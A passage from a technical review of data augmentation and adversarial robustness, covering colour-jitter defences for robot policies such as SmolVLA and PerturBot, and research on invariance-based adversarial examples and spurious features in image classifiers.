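For a robot, Planckian Jitter suggests a compromise between rotating hues freely and never changing them. Classifiers built on it kept nearly constant accuracy in simulated light from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin. Warm white household bulbs fall below that range, at about 2,700 to 3,000 kelvin. An attacker's pure red or green lamp is not on this scale of natural light.

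*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) keeps the strong colour jitter and adds a second task. A small extra network receives the features of both copies and predicts how their alterations differ, for example how much further one copy's hue moved than the other's. It can predict the hue difference only if the features still carry colour. The total loss is the usual matching loss plus a weighted prediction loss, and developers discard the extra network after pretraining.

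In one set of tests, accuracy on flowers rose from 59.19% to 72.18%. Predicting only the colour changes raised it to 71.08%, nearly the whole gain. The team also swapped the red, green and blue channels of pictures and used a simple classifier to identify which of the six possible orders each picture had. Its accuracy was 24.66% with ordinary features and 60.49% with augmentation-aware ones, compared with about 17% for guessing.

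This approach is attractive when the later tasks are unknown, because the developer only has to list the alterations, not the features that will matter. Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary supervised training loses such information, since it assigns the same label to every altered copy of an image. Imitation learning on augmented images likewise assigns the same recorded movement to every copy. However, Lee and colleagues' method only keeps colour readable in an encoder's features. Colour was already readable in the features of the colour-blind SmolVLA's frozen encoder, and the arm still chose at random.

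### The case for destroying labels

ChromaGuard and Planckian Jitter both assume that a good alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, dispute this for networks that must perform several tasks. They note that standard pretraining already uses hue shifts, which can destroy the label in tasks such as identifying birds. Developers who wanted colour invariance could convert every picture to grey, but they seldom do. Tamkin and colleagues think alterations help partly by sometimes hiding an easy feature, so that the network has to learn others as well.

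To test this, the team used a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter pictures to make the encoder's matching task as hard as possible, within a fixed limit on how much it can change them. Adversarial training likewise trains a learner against worst-case changes. The team laid digits, shapes or letters over small photographs to see whether one encoder could learn both the photograph and the overlay. The viewmaker often scribbled over the digits until they were hard to read, but the encoder still identified 94.3% of them, against 86.7% with standard alterations. It also did better on the photographs (69.3% against 58.8%). With letters, the encoder gained 2.8 points on the letters but lost 2.9 on the photographs.

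Tamkin and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simple linear network. Each feature is correlated to some degree between the two copies of an example, and adding noise to a feature lowers its correlation. Suppose one feature is partly learned and another is not yet well learned. Under some further conditions on the size of the weights, adding noise to the first makes the next training step bring the network's estimate of the second closer, on average, to its true direction. So a strong feature can interfere with learning a weak one, and noise can reduce this interference. They acknowledge that the theory is linear and that their four datasets are synthetic.

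The argument supports removing a feature occasionally, provided it remains visible in some of the copies. It gives less support to Naive-Aug, because the recorded movement in the ball task acts as a label, and rotating the hue can make that movement contradict the instruction. Self-supervised pretraining has no such label, so an unreadable digit only makes one example less informative. The few nearly grey images in ChromaGuard are closer to what Tamkin and colleagues describe, since they hide colour without falsifying it.

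### Training on paired views

None of these methods gives a robot model a signal for when its movement should change. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added such a signal to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task in simulation and training makes rewarded movements more likely. The task reward was 1 for completion, with small bonuses for grasping the object, so it contained no information about which visual changes matter.

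For each camera image o, the method builds two further images. In the task-preserving view, the simulator supplies a mask that keeps the pixels of the robot, the target object and the plate it belongs on, and the method replaces everything else with a different empty background. This removes other objects and changes the table's appearance. In the task-altering view, the simulator moves and turns the target and draws the scene again. Training then minimises

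$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o^{\text{pres}}))\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(c,\;D(\pi(o)\,\|\,\pi(o^{\text{alt}}))\big)\big]$$

The first term is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. π(o) is the model's probability distribution over movements for image o, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The second term penalises the model for responding differently to the task-preserving view. The third rewards it for responding differently to the task-altering view, up to a ceiling c. Without the ceiling, the model could lower its loss indefinitely by exaggerating the difference. The weights α and β set the strength of the second and third terms.

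The team fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on one simulated task, putting an object on a plate, and tested them with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, object positions and clutter. The average success rates over the four conditions were as follows, in per cent.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO only | 77.90 | 46.25 |
| with the task-altering term only | not tested | 47.98 |
| with the task-preserving term only | not tested | 58.86 |
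| with both | 87.00 | 62.87 |

Under unfamiliar lighting, π0.5 improved from 28.54% to 51.67%, although neither view ever changed the lighting. Most of the benefit came from learning what to ignore. The task-altering term on its own did not help with new object positions (53.33%, against 56.46% with PPO only), even though it used that kind of change. This is probably because it rewards any change in the movement, whether or not the new movement is right, so the correct direction has to come from the task reward.

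The position test partly checks for lost features, because a model that had stopped using the target's location would fail it. With both terms, π0.5's score on this test rose from 56.46% to 69.38%, so the invariance training did not make it insensitive to position. Peng and colleagues did not run a comparable test for colour or for changes in the instruction, but their mask protects the target's own colour, which makes a loss like SmolVLA's less likely.

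The mask could cause a different loss of perception. If the instruction is to take the bowl next to the cookie box, the box is neither the target nor the destination, so the mask would erase it and training would teach the model to move as if the landmark made no difference. The experiments included no such instructions and took place only in simulation, where the simulator can provide exact masks.

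### PerturBot and its grounding score

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, worked on ordinary robot demonstrations, with no attacker involved. They argue that successful recordings are so regular that a model can predict the movement from the wrong cue. A robot may grasp whatever fills its wrist camera, or lift its gripper after closing it on nothing, since in the recordings a lift always followed. PerturBot changes the training data so that these cues no longer suffice:

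- An image editor adds a plausible extra object to the wrist camera's picture, away from the path of the grasp, and the recorded movement stays the same. The procedure rejects edits that would make the movement wrong.
- Detailed captions name the features that single out the object and the action, such as "upright blue mug".
- Recordings of random motion and failed attempts join the training data, with new instructions that describe what the arm really did.

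The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations and tested it on 50 fixed arrangements of real objects. The success rate was 42% with ordinary fine-tuning, between 52% and 56% with any one of the three changes, and 84% with all three. It was 40% in a further control where the extra objects could appear anywhere in the wrist-camera image, including in the way of the grasp. Those edits could change the correct movement while the label stayed the same, which is also why hue rotation was harmful.

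To find out whether a model responds for the right reason, Liu and colleagues devised GroundFscore. It compares the model's planned movement before and after an edit e to its input o. Some edits should change nothing, such as an object placed out of the way. Others should change the movement by a known amount Δa*, which the team measured from two expert recordings that start in the same state. The score combines two averages:

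$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\pi(e(o))-\pi(o)\|}{\|a^*\|}\right],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle \pi(e(o))-\pi(o),\,\Delta a^*\rangle}{\|\Delta a^*\|^2}\right],\qquad \mathrm{GF}=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

In these formulas, π(o) is the planned movement itself, and a* is the expert's movement for the unedited input. R measures how much the plan changes when it should stay the same, and S measures how much of the required change it makes. The team limits both to the range from 0 to 1. A model that ignores the edited input has a perfect R of 0, but its S is also 0, so its score is 0. S counts only changes in the right direction, so it avoids the weakness of the previous method's task-altering term.

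One comparison shows why both halves are necessary. The team trained a model without the wrist camera and tested whether an object near the wrist could distract it.

| Training | Went for the distractor | Picked the same object when told to | Success on the 50 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 68% | 88% | 42% |
| no wrist camera | 12% | 48% | 26% |
| PerturBot | 20% | 90% | 84% |

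The model without the camera is the most robust of the three in the first column, but it became so by losing evidence it needed, as the second column shows. PerturBot resisted the distractor nearly as well and could still pick up the same object on request. Similarly, PerturBot lifted after an empty grasp in 24% of trials, down from 82%, and still lifted objects it had secured in 92%.

GroundFscore needs no robot trials once the edited inputs exist. Across 36 trained models, its rank correlation with performance on real-robot trials aimed at these shortcuts was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. A score based on R alone had a correlation of 0.44 and ranked the model without a wrist camera above the one with ordinary fine-tuning. The audit in *It's Not Just More Demos* shares the limitation of using R alone, because it uses only edits that preserve the task.

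PerturBot tests for lost features, but only those its edits cover. When a visual edit is meant to change the robot's movement, it does so by shifting the target's position. No edit swaps the colours of two otherwise identical objects, so a model that had lost only its ability to choose by colour could still get a good visual score. A colour swap would be easy to add, since the score can include any edit with a known correct response, but someone would first have to suspect that models might lose this ability.

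## Image classifiers that ignored changes of meaning

Hue rotation harmed SmolVLA because it changed some training images so that the recorded movement was no longer the correct one. Researchers had described the same fault in image classifiers in 2019 and 2020. The fault is easier to define in a classifier than in a robot because a classifier's correct answer is a single label that people can check by looking. Part of the fault can also be derived with a short proof.

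### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways an altered image can make a classifier fail. Here f(x) is the classifier's label for an image x, and O(x) is the true label, which in practice is the label people agree on. An image in which people can't recognise anything has no true label. In both cases, an image x that the classifier labels correctly is changed into x′, by at most ε under some chosen measure of distance.

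- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the classifier's label changes, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that such a small change leaves the true label as it was.
- In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes to another valid label, so O(x′) ≠ O(x), but the classifier's label stays the same.

Standard adversarial training searches only for the first kind. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a useless classifier that gave every image the same label would withstand that search perfectly, because nothing could change its answer.

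Their next example is closer to a robot that has lost one feature. Points lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. A classifier decides which sphere a point is on by measuring its distance from the centre, but it uses only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is right almost every time on test data, because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute very little to the distance. But an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only those ten coordinates, without changing the classifier's answer.

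### What the proof assumes

Suppose that the perturbation set 𝒮 includes a change δ that alters the true label of x. A classifier that is robust at x gives the original label for every change in 𝒮, including this one, so it must be wrong:

$$\delta\in\mathcal{S},\;\; O(x+\delta)\neq O(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x+\delta)=O(x)\neq O(x+\delta)$$

The proof assumes only that the set contains at least one such change and that the classifier is robust over the whole set. It holds for any type of model or change. A set like this is misspecified, and better training can't help, because the model makes more of these errors the more fully the training succeeds.

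The obvious remedy is a smaller set. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this only exchanges one error for another if the measure of distance doesn't match human judgement. They call a measure aligned if every image with the same true label as x is closer to x than every image with a different one. The smallest change that gives x a new label has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{O(x),\bot\}\}$$

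where ⊥ stands for "no recognisable label". Their argument assumes that the measure is misaligned at x. There is then an image x₁ that has the same label as x but is further away than x₂, the nearest image with a different label. It also assumes that the developer sets a single limit ε on the size of changes, and that training secures the right behaviour within that limit and nothing beyond it.

If ε is at least ε\*(x), then x₂ lies within the limit and the classifier gets it wrong. If ε is smaller, x₁ lies outside the limit, and the classifier may change its answer there although the true label is the same. Robustness within a fixed distance therefore can't guarantee that a classifier avoids both errors. This doesn't prove that every model must make one of them, since a perfect classifier would label both images correctly.

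Simple measures of the difference between two images can be badly misaligned with changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one copy of a photograph and added almost invisible random noise to another. Both copies were equally far from the original in straight-line distance between pixel values. This mismatch will occur wherever the important object is small, because replacing it changes few pixels. Objects on a robot's table are often this small.

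Finding an aligned measure is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could classify every image correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

### A 3 that becomes a 5

The experiments used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The distance between an original image and an altered one can be measured by the ℓ₀ norm, which is the number of pixels changed, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

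Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that people read as a 5 after changes to 20 of its 784 pixels. The two digits differ mainly in the upper half, where the stroke below the top bar runs down the right side in a 3 and the left side in a 5, so changing a few pixels can turn one into the other. In the notation above, O(x) = 3, O(x′) = 5, and the ℓ₀ distance is 20. Researchers commonly reported robustness within limits that allow a change this large, and a classifier that is robust within such a limit still labels the altered image a 3.

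An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 instead lets a white stroke fade to 0.6 and black background brighten to 0.4. A new stroke can then be two thirds as bright as the faded one, which is often enough to change how people read the digit.

To make such images automatically, the researchers found the closest training digit with a different label, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For the ℓ₀ norm, they divided the pixels that differed into clusters and kept only those needed to change the digit, using a generative model to judge the result. Successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ norm, they blended the original towards a digit of another class as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. None of these methods used the classifiers under test, so all of them were tested on the same images.

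### How people and classifiers labelled the digits

Forty people then labelled 100 digit images each, half of them unaltered. The labels were unanimous for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so disagreement over the altered ones was due to the alterations.

The automatic method changed the label people gave to 55 of 100 images under the ℓ₀ norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it changed the label for 21 of 100 images with a limit of 0.3 and 37 of 100 with a limit of 0.4, compared with 88% of the handmade images at the 0.4 limit. The papers define success as 70% of people agreeing on a new label, but by that rule the ℓ₀ count should be 48 rather than 55, because people kept the old label for 34 images and reached no consensus on 18. The 55 probably includes images where the most common answer was new but fell short of 70%.

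The table gives each classifier's percentage agreement with people on the automatically generated images whose label had changed, as reported in 2020. All six scored 99% on unaltered digits.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| adversarially trained, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| adversarially trained, straight-line distance limit 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
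| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| ℓ₀ Sparse | 38 | 19 | 27 |

The last three use other defences. ABS classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it, Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white, and ℓ₀ Sparse filters the image first. Excessive invariance is therefore not limited to adversarial training. The results for Binary-ABS also show that an ordinary robustness score can be misleading. Under conventional attacks with a limit of 0.4, it kept the original label on 60% of digits. When changes within the same limit made people see a different digit, it agreed with them only 8% of the time.

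Every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one, but the size of the gap depends on which undefended classifier is used. Jacobsen and colleagues had reported that theirs scored only 54% on the images with few changed pixels, slightly below two of the defended models, and 0% on the images with a limit of 0.3. The five defended models have identical scores in both papers on the first set, so the gap there grew only because the researchers compared them with a different undefended network. The scores for the 0.3 limit also come from just 21 images.

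A second experiment in the 2020 paper avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, with ℓ∞ limits between 0 and 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's labels. They found the same trend in a similar series of networks trained against changes to a small number of pixels.

They also tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. It came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 could make it give a label other than the original. On the 100 automatic images with that limit, the network matched the original label 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. People had changed their label for 37 of these images, so a network that always gave the original label would also match people's labels 63% of the time. On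 the handmade images, the network matched people's labels for 12%, and people had kept the original label for 12%. The proof was correct, but for many images it guaranteed a label that people considered wrong.

### Invariance beyond the limit

Overly large limits don't seem to fully explain these results. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the altered digits than an undefended network was.

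The network trained with a limit of 0.2 is the clearest case. Its protection against ordinary attacks hardly extended beyond that limit, since it kept the correct label on only 6% of digits under attacks of size 0.3. Yet it was more likely than an undefended network to miss changes of meaning of size 0.3 and above. The short proof doesn't predict this harmful invariance beyond the training limit, because it covers only changes inside the set. This result comes from experiments on one set of small digits, so it may not hold for larger networks or for colour.

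A simple model by Tramèr and colleagues helps explain why such networks do well on ordinary digits. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the true label, and a second feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1. In the real world, x₂ has almost nothing to do with the label, but in the dataset that researchers collect, the two nearly always have the same sign. A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore almost always right on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change slightly larger than ½ can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, while the classifier's answer stays the same.

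In this model, training for robustness to changes of 0.99 favours x₂ because x₂ is hard to change. Similarly, in MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and remains one under changes of 0.4 per pixel. Such a clue is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the correct answer in the data without determining it.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to make these clues less useful by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

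### Choosing a better set

The proof does not apply when the set of allowed alterations contains no change of meaning. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives grounds for optimism, because it found that pictures from different classes in four image datasets lie much further apart than the usual limits on alterations. It proves that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust. But it measured distances between pictures in the datasets, and an altered picture may show a new object without resembling any of those pictures. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of MNIST, whose digits are centred and straightened, might not contain their altered digits.

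Attacks on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, are usually allowed to change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range, but some changes within this limit alter what a photograph shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes an attack within the limit on a network that was then the most robust available. The network mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 attacked photographs, which three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled. By the team's criteria, 727 of the 2,629 no longer showed the original object clearly enough to count as fair tests.

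For 39% of the 727 photographs, most of the people gave the same new label as the network. The benchmark counted these labels as mistakes, even though the network had responded to a change of meaning as people did. Adversarial training with the same limit would penalise the network for this too. The team didn't check the 7,371 attacked photographs on which the network kept the original label, so the study doesn't show how often the network ignored a change that people would have noticed.

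Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the fixed distance with a measure that depends on the direction of the change:

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here u ranges over the unsafe directions, those in which a large enough change to x would alter its true label, and g is how far x can move in direction u before its true label changes. The score d is therefore the largest fraction of the distance to another class that δ covers in any unsafe direction. A change that alters the true label goes past g in its own direction, so it scores above 1, and a set limited to scores of at most 1 excludes it.

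Computing the exact measure requires knowing where every class begins and ends, which is the alignment problem again, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from up to 50 training pictures of each of the other classes. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, their score could separate most common disturbances, such as noise and blur, from changes that turned one class into another, which no ℓ∞ limit could do. But their list of safe disturbances includes changes in saturation, which would not be safe for a robot that has to choose between a red and a pink object. A developer would have to estimate the unsafe directions again for the robot's own tasks.

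Another approach keeps a large set of allowed alterations but doesn't require the original answer for all of them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a mixture of the network's predictions for the original and altered images as the training target when the altered image might look different to people. Robot training could apply the same idea by no longer requiring the recorded movement when an alteration might have changed which object is the right one.

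### Newer comparisons with human judgement

The digit experiments are old and used networks that are tiny by current standards. Three papers from 2026 compare larger or more recent classifiers with people, but none repeats the original test of small changes that alter the label.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer some evidence in favour of robust training. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones confidently assigned a narrower range of images to a class, although even the most robust one included vastly more than people would. Robust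 training may therefore reduce invariance over the space of all images while increasing it close to real ones, the region that the digit experiments tested.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to photographs while keeping the network's label the same. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave every image its original label, while a second, independent network recognised only about 49% of them. Adversarial training didn't reduce the effect. Most of these images became coloured noise instead of turning into another object, so they don't meet the definition of an invariance-based adversarial example. Only five people took part in the direct comparison with human vision.

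Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each person's choice, so these figures show only that none of the four was closer to human judgement than the rest. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

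The mismatch shows that a high robustness score is poor evidence that a classifier's class boundaries match people's. It can't be attributed to adversarial training, because Reznik and colleagues tested no undefended classifiers. The results also don't contradict the classifiers' claimed robustness, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

### The whole hue circle as a perturbation set

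The proof applies directly to Naive-Aug, the defence with full hue rotation that Watanabe and colleagues tested. Some of its hue shifts change which ball is red, so a model that is robust over the full range must reach for the wrong ball in those cases. Random augmentation doesn't enforce that much robustness, but the defended SmolVLA came close enough to choose between the balls at about chance. This failure is worse than the digit classifiers' in one respect, because it occurs with no attacker present, in scenes as ordinary as a table on which the red and blue balls have swapped places. The classifiers that ignored changes to digits still scored 99% on normal data, because the altered digits were unlike ordinary ones. Even a hue range too narrow to turn blue into red may not be safe, because the digit networks trained with small limits also became less responsive to larger changes. A robot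 model trained with such a range therefore still needs to be tested on choosing objects by colour.

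## Classifiers that shifted their reliance to other features

Some digit classifiers ignored changes that altered the correct answer because their perturbation sets included such changes. Excluding those changes would remove this cause, but adversarial training shifts a model's reliance between features even when every allowed change preserves the correct answer. The model relies less on features that an attacker can easily disturb and more on features that are harder to disturb, whether or not they determine the answer.

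### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial task that shows the effect in its simplest form. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability }0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

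The first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others follows a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean leans very slightly towards the label. Take d = 10,000 and η = 2/√d = 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 50.8% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The sign of the average is right with probability

$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{N}(\eta,\,1/d)>0\big]=\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})=\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%$$

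where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With η = 3/√d, the paper's own example, the figure is above 99%.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. This is too small to reverse the sign of x₁, and much smaller than the ordinary variation in the weak features. But it can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that their average points to the wrong label. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers, in per cent, under this shift.

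| Classifier uses | Clean | Attacked | Clean examples where x₁ is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.7 |
| best combination of all features | 99.2 | 9.8 | 89.7 |
| x₁ only | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |

The robust choice is to use x₁ alone. This lowers clean accuracy by about four points compared with the best combination, which seems a reasonable trade for the protection. As the last column shows, the loss comes from examples where x₁ is wrong. The robust classifier gets all of these wrong, although the weak features usually contained the right answer. It would score 100% on a test set where x₁ happened to be right every time.

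Every classifier faces this trade-off. An attacked example with a correct x₁ looks like an ordinary example of the opposite label with a wrong x₁, so a classifier that gets more of these attacked examples right gets more of those ordinary ones wrong. A correct x₁ is 19 times as common as a wrong one (95% against 5%). Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ can therefore classify at most a fraction 19δ of attacked examples correctly. Clean accuracy of 99% limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

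A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it is easy to see how adversarial training drops the weak features. A feature with weight wᵢ raises the average score for the correct label by wᵢ𝔼[yxᵢ], while an attacker who can change the feature by ε lowers that score by ε|wᵢ|. The feature is therefore worth keeping only if its correlation with the label, |𝔼[yxᵢ]|, is greater than ε. With ε = 0.04, training keeps x₁, which has a correlation of 0.9, and reduces the weight of a weak feature, which has a correlation of 0.02, to zero.

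Tsipras and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only a few of the pixels most correlated with the label made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did, so dropping features was apparently enough. Larger networks also lose some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against changes of 8/255 lowered it from 92.2% to 79.6% and raised accuracy under attack from zero to 41.9%.

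The researchers also saw a benefit in this. The pixels that most affected their robust networks traced edges and other visible parts of objects, whereas those that most affected ordinary networks looked like noise. They reasoned that people also ignore tiny changes, so a network trained to ignore them should see more as people do. But their construction doesn't specify what x₁ is, so it could be the object's shape or the background.

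### Core and spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examined that possibility in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They divided features into core features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones. Their model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. Without an attacker, the best weights on the spurious features are zero, because these features add no information once the core features are known.

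With an attacker who can change the input by up to ε in the ℓp norm, the average worst-case squared error is

$$L(\theta)=\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here σ_θ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights. Training now has to keep both small. The type of attack determines how that size is measured, and therefore whether training favors spurious features.

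Suppose a core feature and a spurious one have almost the same value in every example, so the model can move weight between them with little loss of accuracy. The table shows the penalised size of the weights for three ways of making nearly the same prediction. In the last column, the spurious feature has three times the scale, so it needs only a third of the weight.

| Limit on the attack | Core only | Half on each | Spurious only, at triple scale |
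|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ (sum of all changes) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ℓ₂ (straight-line distance) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits, the attacker must divide a fixed budget among the features. Spreading the model's weight across features reduces the damage from each part of that budget, so the model benefits from using the spurious feature too. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so spreading the weight brings no benefit. Because the spurious feature is also slightly less accurate, the model performs best without it. The exception is a spurious feature with a larger scale, which a change of ε disturbs proportionally less.

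Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two core and three spurious features. The share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with the attack budget under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, but under ℓ∞ it rose only when they scaled those features up. When they changed the correlations in the test data, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

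The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This reasonably describes an object and its background, but it fits the colour and shape of a ball less well because the same pixels show both.

### Objects on other backgrounds

The team then tested 20 adversarially trained versions of ResNet, a standard image classifier. The versions covered two network sizes, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ limits, and five attack budgets for each limit. All were trained on ImageNet, and the team compared them with ordinary networks of the same sizes.

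One test, ImageNet-9, places objects on backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class as the object or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network depends on the background. This difference was larger than in the ordinary network for nine of the ten ℓ₂ models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For the larger ResNet trained with the strongest ℓ₂ attack, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

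In another test, Waterbirds, networks classify birds as land birds or water birds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. The team kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. Accuracy fell more on mismatched backgrounds for all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models than for the ordinary networks. Because every final layer had ordinary training, the difference must come from the features available to it.

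Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate overall, and a network that recognises objects poorly may rely on the background for that reason alone. The larger ordinary ResNet scored 75.8% on ImageNet, while the version trained with the strongest ℓ₂ attack scored 56.1%. To allow for this difference, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on altered photographs by its ImageNet accuracy. The ratio stayed roughly constant for noise and blur, which affect object and background alike, but fell for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes. ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so backgrounds may account for only part of that fall.

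For a more direct measurement, the researchers added noise to either the object or the background and compared the losses in accuracy. On a task with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, only ℓ₂ training did. The researchers suspect that backgrounds distinguish 1,000 narrow classes less clearly than ten broad ones, which would give backgrounds a smaller scale in the theory's sense, but they did not measure this.

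The evidence is therefore good for ℓ₂ training and mixed for ℓ∞ training. Chance alone would produce five or six models out of ten, and the ten models are closely related. In a further set of wider networks, ℓ∞ training sometimes appeared to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory doesn't explain.

In another experiment, the team tinted CIFAR-10 photographs red for five classes and green for the other five, with some exceptions, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks withstood attacks on similarly tinted test images. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy without attacks. A high robustness score can thus partly reflect reliance on a spurious cue that would mislead the network elsewhere.

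### When small attacks reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identified conditions under which the effect reverses in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Each of their examples has a core feature, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Each feature forms two overlapping normal clusters, one for each of its values, and is easier to use when the clusters are further apart.

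The researchers trained a linear classifier, used it once to generate attacked copies of the data, and trained a second classifier on those copies. They then tested both on clean data in which the spurious feature carried no information. With an attack budget of 0.01, ℓ∞ perturbations improved the second classifier's accuracy in two situations:

- The spurious correlation was moderate. This held over a broad range of cluster distances.
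- The correlation was severe, but the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one.

When the correlation was severe and the spurious feature was the easier one, both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy. Under ℓ₂, the team found no consistent region of improvement.

Their formula for the second classifier suggests why. If both features have variance 1 and their cluster centres lie at ±μ₁ (core) and ±μ₂ (spurious), the ratio of the weights after an ℓ∞ attack is

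$$\frac{w_{\text{spurious}}}{w_{\text{core}}}=\frac{c\,\mu_2-\varepsilon}{\mu_1-\varepsilon}$$

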